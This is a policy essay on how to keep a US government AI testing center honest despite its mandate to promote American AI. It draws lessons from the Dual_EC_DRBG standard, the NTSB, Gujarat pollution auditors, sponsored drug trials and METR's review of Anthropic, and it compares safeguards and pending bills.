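Ron Rivest, a cryptographer on the panel, thought that few people might have used the method and that the direct harm might be small. In a passage quoted by Threatpost, he called the damage to NIST's credibility "considerable" because every other standard NIST had developed with the NSA now needed a critical review. NIST answered the committee's recommendations in a report the following February (NIST (2015)).

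NIST failed here because it relied on a better-staffed agency that may have had an interest in keeping the standard weak. Neither payment nor promotion explains the failure. NIST did have a general mission to promote American innovation in 2006, but a competent promoter would have wanted the algorithm removed, because a suspected back door in an American standard was bad for American business. RSA had to tell its own customers to switch.

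The US center could face the same problem. It has perhaps 30 people and works with the intelligence agencies, and the June 2026 order gave the director of the NSA the main say over which models count as dangerously capable of hacking. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it might prefer to keep a model's useful flaw or ability secret. There is no evidence that this has happened.

The center's position is worse than NIST's in one respect, because outsiders could not inspect a classified benchmark. NIST had to publish the whole algorithm so that people could use it, and outsiders found the trapdoor in little more than a year. Even then, NIST didn't act until a leak forced it to.

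### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows how much a body can achieve with recommendations alone. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other transport, then proposes changes. It can't ground aircraft, fine airlines or rewrite rules.

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 as part of the new Transportation Department. In 1974 Congress decided that this was a mistake, because no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other", according to NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The department ran and regulated much of the transport system, so an accident might expose its own failures. Congress wanted investigators free to reach conclusions "that may be critical" of the regulators,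 as quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can’t require them*. The board became a separate agency in April 1975.

Congress worried mainly that investigators might have to criticize their parent department's own decisions. The department also had a promotional role, since the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of it, had an official duty to promote aviation until 1996. But Congress's stated reason would apply to any parent agency in that position, whether or not it also promotes an industry. The US center faces the same conflict whenever it tests a model that the Commerce Department has just restricted or approved.

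The National Transportation Safety Board, which has fewer than 400 employees, had made about 12,600 recommendations by 2007, with an average acceptance rate of 82% (NTSB, 2007). By 2017 it had made more than 14,500, and recipients had acted favorably on more than 80% of them, according to AIN's *NTSB Marks 50th Anniversary* (2017).

However, the board itself decides whether a response is acceptable, and it can raise its acceptance rate by asking for things that people are willing to do. The 82% rate in 2007 still left more than 2,000 recommendations that nobody followed. The Lawrence Journal-World blamed money, politics and the limits of technology for inaction and long delays. Without the rate from before 1975, nobody can say how much the board's independence contributed.

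Two other advantages probably helped the NTSB a good deal. The board has legal authority to inspect wreckage and records and to subpoena evidence, so an airline can't respond to a critical report by withholding evidence from the next crash. It can compel access, though it can't order anyone to fix what it finds. Plane crashes are also public knowledge, and people expect a report. An AI tester that examines an unreleased model has neither advantage.

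The NTSB invites manufacturers and airlines to help establish the facts of an accident because they know the equipment best, but it analyzes those facts and writes the conclusions without them. Defenders of partnership are right that testers need companies' knowledge, but the NTSB can use that knowledge without a duty to help the companies sell anything.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Unlike these histories, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much a tester's dependence shifts its results, using a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. The auditors couldn't penalize anyone, but the regulator could. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

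The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories to stay under the usual system and changed several terms at once for the auditors of the rest. They assigned these auditors at random, so a factory could no longer pick a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at some of the factories, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians' readings.

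Under the usual system, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report a factory as compliant. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest ones accounted for most of the reduction.

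Some firms audited factories in both groups, and in the same period they reported more honestly under the new terms than under the old ones. So the difference didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The experiment can't show which change had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced all the changes together.

The auditors were under pressure because the factories paid them and could choose someone else the next year. No auditor had a mandate to promote Gujarati industry. AI companies don't pay the US center or UK AISI for their evaluations, but they decide who gets the next model, which gives them similar power over a tester that needs models to justify its existence.

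The direction of the effect probably carries over to government AI testers better than its size does. The auditors were private businesses selling a cheap service, and many factories seem to have been buying only a certificate. Government scientists have salaries that don't depend on one company's goodwill, and professional reputations that a false measurement could ruin. They also rarely have a legal limit that they could report results just below. An AI tester's close calls are mostly about wording and comparisons, which nobody can check by going back to take a second measurement.

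The auditors in the experiment who shaded their readings had money at stake. The promotion mandate is a line in a task list and pays the staff nothing, so critics who expect it to have effects of a similar size need to explain what else would make the staff follow it. The most obvious candidate is fear of a superior.

### Drug and device studies that manufacturers pay for

Medicine has much more evidence on sponsorship. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed it in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. Their review covered 75 papers that each compared studies sponsored by drug or medical device manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors.

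The review reports its results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to have a given outcome. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean if 50 of every 100 independent studies had the outcome.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Sponsored studies per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 | 64 |
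| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Too uncertain to say |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 67 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 42 |

The sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients randomly and keeping track of them, and better at blinding, which means concealing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard quality checks did not detect an industry bias. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak rival, or with a poor dose of a good one, and otherwise run the trial well.

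Those are framing choices, and the last row of the table also concerns framing, since the conclusions of sponsored studies were less likely to match their own data. The US center's September 2025 release on DeepSeek had a similar fault. Its measurements were defensible, but its headings went further than the evidence. The sponsorship review suggests that readers should check the comparisons and the summary for slant even when the laboratory work is sound.

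This was not an experiment, so some of the difference may have an innocent cause. Companies may pay for trials of the drugs they already have good reason to think will work. The estimates for devices also rest on much less evidence than the estimates for drugs.

The pressure again comes from payment, and the sponsor often designs the study too. The closest equivalent in AI is a private firm that tests a model under contract to its developer, as Trajectory Labs did for Anthropic. Government testers are less similar, because a ministry that promotes AI may want a good result for the product, as a drug company does, but it doesn't usually own the data or choose the scientists for each study. The US center might be closer to the drug company case if White House officials now decide what it works on.

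### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has no mandate to promote AI and takes no fee from the companies it examines, but it does need access to them. In November 2026 it published the results of an unusually close look at Anthropic, in which it tried to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

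They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The public can't see a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching these conclusions, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it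 could and couldn't discuss.

That right to disclose matters because it lets readers know when evidence has been left out. Readers of METR's assessment know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, so they can trust the conclusion less if they want to. When a tester doesn't publish a report, readers don't know whether one was written.

Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, soon asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one within a week.

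METR read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and still disagreed with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of the risk report. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

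A tester that depended on Anthropic for everything it saw still exposed a flattering choice of words, and Anthropic let it publish the criticism. The company may have judged that visibly trying to suppress the criticism would do more harm than allowing it.

METR ran an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. None of the four could veto the final report, which was an improvement on some previous agreements. But a company could leave at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had shaped that offer and made it slower to contest redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor especially relevant. It also tried not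 to invite comparisons between the companies.

These are much the same small concessions that critics expect a promotion mandate to produce, but a tester with no such mandate made them because it wanted to be invited back. Money wasn't the cause either, unless one counts the free use of models, which METR also acknowledges receiving from several companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that meets those conditions still needs Anthropic's permission to look inside the company.

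Of these cases, METR's applies most directly to the government testers, because METR works with the same companies, also on a voluntary basis. The main difference in subject is that evidence about a company's research speed is mostly commercially secret, while findings about a model's safeguards often aren't. A government tester ought to be able to insist on better terms than METR, because a government can offer contracts or threaten to withhold export licenses.

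### What the mandate could add

Each kind of pressure should benefit somebody different, which gives outsiders a way to look for the mandate's own effect.

| Source of pressure | Who should get gentler reports | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Whoever pays | Gujarat's factories |
| Voluntary access | Companies whose next model the tester wants to see | METR's concessions |
| A superior's wishes | Whomever the superior wants to help | AD-X2 |
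| Reliance on another agency's expertise | The other agency | Dual_EC_DRBG |
| The tester's own promotion mandate | All of the country's companies, including those the tester doesn't need | None of these cases |

The US center's publication pattern fits two of these rows equally well. Since June 2025 it has published full evaluations only of Chinese models that anyone can download. Both a promoter of American AI and a neutral tester afraid of losing access to OpenAI and Anthropic would do that. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss doesn't clearly distinguish the two, because the center might spare that model to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

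A better test would be how the center treats an American developer that releases its models openly and has no agreement with the center. A harsh report on such a company would not put the center's access at risk, so if the center still went easy on the company, the more likely reason would be the mandate or a superior's wishes. The reverse case would be a foreign company that voluntarily gave the center an unreleased model. The center would treat that company gently if it were worried about access, but not if it were intent on American dominance.

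The need for access is a weak explanation on its own for the center's complete silence about American models. METR and UK AISI depend on the same companies for access, and both have published findings those companies can't have liked, though they compromised on details, timing and redactions.

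## Safeguards that do not require a power to block

Because METR had secured the right in advance, it could tell its readers that Anthropic had removed evidence. The US center could adopt similar rules without gaining any power over companies. Such rules wouldn't stop its staff or their superiors from wanting to help the industry, but they would limit how far anyone could act on that wish without outsiders noticing.

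### A public register of tests

The simplest rule would require the center to publicly list every test it performs, even when the result stays secret. Each entry would name the model and give the dates, the subjects tested, the hours spent and the kind of access the testers had. To protect a company's plans, the center could post the entry on the day the model is released.

At present the center can hide a bad result because readers can't tell whether it withheld a result or never tested the model. Suppose again that 20 of 100 models have a serious problem, and that the center tests 50 and finds 10 bad and 40 sound. It withholds the 10 bad results and five sound ones that contain sensitive detail, and publishes the other 35. Readers see no report on 65 models, of which 20 have a problem. A public register of tested models would let them separate the 15 models the center tested from the 50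 it didn't.

| What readers can see | Chance of a problem if tested but unreported | Chance of a problem if never tested |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports only | 31% | 31% |
| Published reports and a register | 67% | 20% |

Even though the center has revealed no further results, a hospital that refuses any model with more than a 50% chance of a problem now avoids all ten models the center knows are faulty. It also avoids five sound ones, so the developers of those five have a reason to ask the center for at least a summary.

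A register therefore makes it harder for the center to publish results selectively, and the hours listed in each entry would also expose a suspiciously short test. Readers learn much less from it if the center publishes no results. If all 50 stay secret, a tested model is as likely to have a problem as an untested one, since 10 of the 50 have one and the rate among untested models is also 20%. American models have been in roughly that position since 2025. Even then, reporters and legislators could use a register to see which results to ask for.

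A company with doubts about its model might refuse a test to keep it among those at 20%. The center could discourage this by also listing the models it asked for and didn't get.

Medicine already has registers like this. American law requires the sponsors of most drug trials to list them on a public website soon after enrolling the first patient, so outsiders can see when results are missing. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill for a voluntary program that would collect reports of AI flaws in a national database. The database would record flaws but not tests, so a model with no entry might be sound or might never have been tested.

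### Tests fixed in advance

A tester who picks benchmarks after seeing the scores can choose how large a gap between models to report. The center could limit this by publishing a dated list before testing starts, with its benchmarks, their weights and its rule for choosing comparison models. It stated in its May 2026 report on DeepSeek that it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, but outsiders had no dated list to check.

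Private tests can be on the list too. The center could run the file of questions through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Changing one question would change the string, and nobody could work out the questions from it. When the center retired the test and released the file, anyone could recompute the string and confirm that the questions had not changed.

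Attacks on safeguards are harder to specify in advance, because a good attacker improvises. The center could instead commit to a level of effort, such as the same number of staff and hours for every developer's model. It could not then attack a favored company's model for a day and a rival's for a month.

Companies would have little reason to object, since they would know what to expect. But announcing public benchmarks early would tempt developers to train for them, and any suite becomes too easy as models improve. The center could add tests partway through the year if it labeled them as new and reported scores with and without them.

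### Publication after a delay

A default duty to publish would limit the center's control over which results it publishes and when. The center would have to publish a summary within a fixed time after a model's release, say 90 days, unless a named official signed an exception with a reason and an expiry date. Officials can now withhold a report by doing nothing, but under this rule they would have to leave a record.

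Security researchers already use such deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

Ninety days is a long time to wait for a report on an AI model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so a report on it would have appeared on 7 September, in the same month that the company was withholding Fable 5's successor from British testers. A short summary on release day, with the details later, would serve buyers better.

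Publishing a flaw can help attackers, and delaying publication solves this only if the developer can repair the model in the meantime. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix every copy at once, but nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Some repairs also stop only particular attacks. UK AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had just blocked. The center could therefore publish roughly how long its attack took and what the model then did, but leave out the prompts, much as UK AISI did for Fable 5.

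The more serious drawback is that companies may share less if they know a report will follow. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted public reports in 2024, but nobody knows whether they would accept a permanent duty to publish. They would probably mind less if their competitors faced the same duty, because an embarrassing finding loses a company less business when customers can also see its rivals' flaws.

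### Limits on company review

A company should see a draft before publication, because it may notice an error or a detail that would help a thief. The center could limit the company's objections to those two grounds. The company would have, say, two weeks to object in writing, and the center would decide which changes to make. The report would state how many changes the company requested on each ground and how many the center made. This process would mainly constrain wording, and it would stop a company from vetoing a whole report.

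The National Transportation Safety Board already does something similar. Manufacturers help it establish the facts but don't write the conclusions. AI companies would probably resist more than airlines do, because they can refuse the next test. They would also want to protect trade secrets unrelated to security. The center could accept that as a third ground for removing material if it told readers each time it did so.

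The AI Security and Innovation Act, now before Congress, could make this safeguard harder to adopt. The bill would write the center into law, but its June text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would bar the director from publishing information a company had shared unless the company consented. A test score is arguably the center's own information, but a company's lawyers could argue that the model's answers came from the company. If they succeeded, the company could veto most reports. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that excludes the center's own findings from the consent rule.

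The same clause would bar any government from using the shared information to regulate the company's related activities. That should make companies more candid with the testers. It might also stop the Commerce Department's export bureau from acting on a danger that a company had disclosed.

### Joint reports with another country's institute

A foreign partner doesn't answer to the US Commerce Secretary, so it can object to a slanted comparison or headline in a joint report. It also knows what the report contained if Washington shelves it. The center and UK AISI worked together on two American models in 2024 and on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. If each institute could publish alone when the other declined, the partnership would constrain which results are published as well as how they are worded.

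The June text would let the center share information and exchange staff with similar institutes outside adversary countries, but would not require it to. Companies would have to trust two governments instead of one, and by the autumn OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly withholding new models from British testers. Export controls can also limit this sharing. While the June restrictions on Mythos and Fable were in force, Anthropic would have needed a license to give British testers access, because they would have counted as foreign persons. UK AISI also depends on these companies for access, so it may be cautious about the same findings.

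### Confidential reports to legislators

Some findings are too dangerous to publish, but a few members of Congress could still read them. The intelligence committees have long received classified reports this way. If the center gave a committee its full results and a list of everything it had withheld, someone outside the executive branch could compare the two. This is the only one of these safeguards that would also cover the center's private advice to officials, provided the committee received copies of the briefings.

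The June text requires a yearly report to one House and one Senate committee, covering the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, new AI capabilities, and international competition. The report would not have to list the tests performed or the reports withheld. The Commerce Secretary would submit it, although the Secretary is one of the people whose influence legislators would want to check.

Companies should find confidential disclosure to legislators easier to accept than publication, since their customers would learn nothing, though they would still worry about leaks. Anthropic's refusal in December to give a British parliamentary committee the full text of METR's assessment suggests that legislators can't count on companies to share even a confidential copy voluntarily. Members who found something alarming could not tell voters, but they could question the director in private and change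 the center's budget.

### The three bills

None of the three main proposals to reorganize the government's oversight of advanced AI includes all these safeguards, and none had become law by early December 2026.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act (June text) | Draft Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | The center, inside NIST | The center, inside Commerce | A new under secretary of Commerce |
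| Who appoints its head | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Funding authorized per year | $20 million | $100 million, plus fees from industry | None |
| Main method | Voluntary tests by the center | Audits by private firms the center licenses | Audits by private firms the under secretary licenses |
| Power to stop a model | None | Attorneys general can ask courts for injunctions | Emergency orders by the Secretary |
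| Progress | Approved by House committee in June | Discussion draft, partly carried into the FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, under revision in November |

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the only one of the three devoted to the center. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had called $20 million in funding "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, Roll Call reported. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on specially hired experts, which the June text set at 15. The committee added the task of evaluating trends in AI that does AI research autonomously. None of the amendments the committee listed concerned publication or the director's independence.

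The bill's list of activities would only partly satisfy critics of promotion. It leaves out the current instructions to "enhance U.S. innovation" and to fight burdensome foreign regulation, but it includes supporting "continued leadership in the United States" in AI research, development and evaluation. The promotion mandate would become milder. It would also become harder to remove, because a future Secretary can rewrite a departmental statement but not a law. The whole section would expire after five years.

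The Great American AI Act is a much broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office describes a center that would license private auditors and could revoke a license for "material failures of independence". The center would also receive the audit reports, and state attorneys general could ask for copies, so more officials could see what the public doesn't. The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called this a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Most Democrats also thought the provision too broad, and Transformer judged in July that it had left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

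Obernolte and Trahan then turned the draft's rules for leading developers into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version and promised to release the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by 4 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

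The July version did not mention the center. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill created the new under secretary in a single line of its definitions, with no budget or special hiring authority. The Commerce Secretary would fill the post without Senate confirmation, which every other under secretary in the department needs. The center could therefore have kept its promotional tasks while a separate official regulated the industry, but both would have answered to the same Secretary. Outsiders would also have learned little from the audits, because the bill exempted the reports from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026).

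Two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would also give a regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block models. According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the center limit how fast models' capabilities grow. If Congress gave the center that authority without removing its promotional tasks, it would recreate the combination of promotion and regulation that it broke up at the Atomic Energy Commission.

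Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### A statute and a fixed term

A statute can make the other safeguards durable, although it does not by itself constrain what the center tests or how it words a report. A Secretary could quietly close a register that a Secretary had set up, but would need Congress's agreement to end one required by law. Companies might also welcome a statute, because they could rely on its promise of confidentiality more than on one from an official who may be gone in three months.

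A fixed-term director would have less reason to soften a finding to keep the job. The June text sets no term for the director, and the Secretary could presumably dismiss them at will. But a term alone protects very little. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, and President Trump fired the incumbent in August 2025, within hours of a weak jobs report.

Congress could also require written reasons before a dismissal, as it does for inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. The jobs report was already public when the commissioner was dismissed, because the bureau publishes on a schedule announced in advance. A publication timetable might therefore protect the center's findings better than a fixed term protects its director.

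### Moving the center

The case for moving the center out of the Commerce Department is that the department's main mission is economic growth, which some lawmakers thought could conflict with safety testing. The Secretary is supposed to help American companies sell abroad, and an alarming report on an American model makes that harder. Deleting the promotional lines from the center's task list wouldn't remove this conflict, because its staff would still work for the Secretary.

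Other departments have their own interests. According to Transformer, the Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which makes it a partner of the firms it would be testing. Under the Great American draft, the Energy Secretary would also help lead efforts to promote American AI standards abroad, so moving the center there would put it under another promoter of AI. The War Department buys AI and fought publicly with Anthropic over the terms of its use. The State Department has expertise in diplomacy, but the center would need to keep or rebuild its technical support there.

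According to Transformer, the Great American draft would move the center out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. That would do little about the growth mission, and the center could lose the protection of NIST's scientific reputation and publication review process. The AI Security and Innovation Act does not settle whether the center should move. Transformer wrote that the bill calls for a study of a move, but under the June text the Secretary "may" conduct one, and it would cover only destinations within the department.

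Full independence, which Congress gave the National Transportation Safety Board in 1975, would leave the center with no parent department. But with perhaps 30 people, the center would struggle to provide its own lawyers, secure computers and access to classified knowledge. Some staff might also leave during the move, and the center had already lost Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, by the summer.

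A small independent agency might also lose influence in Washington. Congress could address that without moving the center. The June text would include the director in any White House process on AI policy and allow assessments to go directly to the National Security Council. Transformer did not expect the center to leave NIST soon.

### What all three sides could accept

Critics of the promotion mandate, defenders of partnership and people who blame political control could probably all accept a register, tests fixed in advance and confidential reports to legislators. These would let critics look for selective publication without forcing companies to reveal flaws to their customers. People who blame political control would want the rules in a statute, and defenders of partnership could agree if it also protected trade secrets.

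Joint reports could also win general support if companies could still choose which governments saw an unreleased model, though this would weaken the reports. A duty to publish findings after a delay is more contentious. Defenders of partnership might accept it for problems a company had already fixed, but critics would want it most for problems the company had not fixed. Limits on company review divide the two sides similarly, because a company that can't veto a report may refuse the test.

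Agreement is less likely on moving the center or deleting its promotional tasks. Defenders of partnership think those tasks help the center obtain models, and people who blame political control expect little from moving it to a department whose head still answers to the president.

The easiest place to start is the yearly report that the AI Security and Innovation Act already requires. Congress could require it to list the evaluations the center completed that year and, for each one the center didn't publish, to name the official who decided to withhold it.
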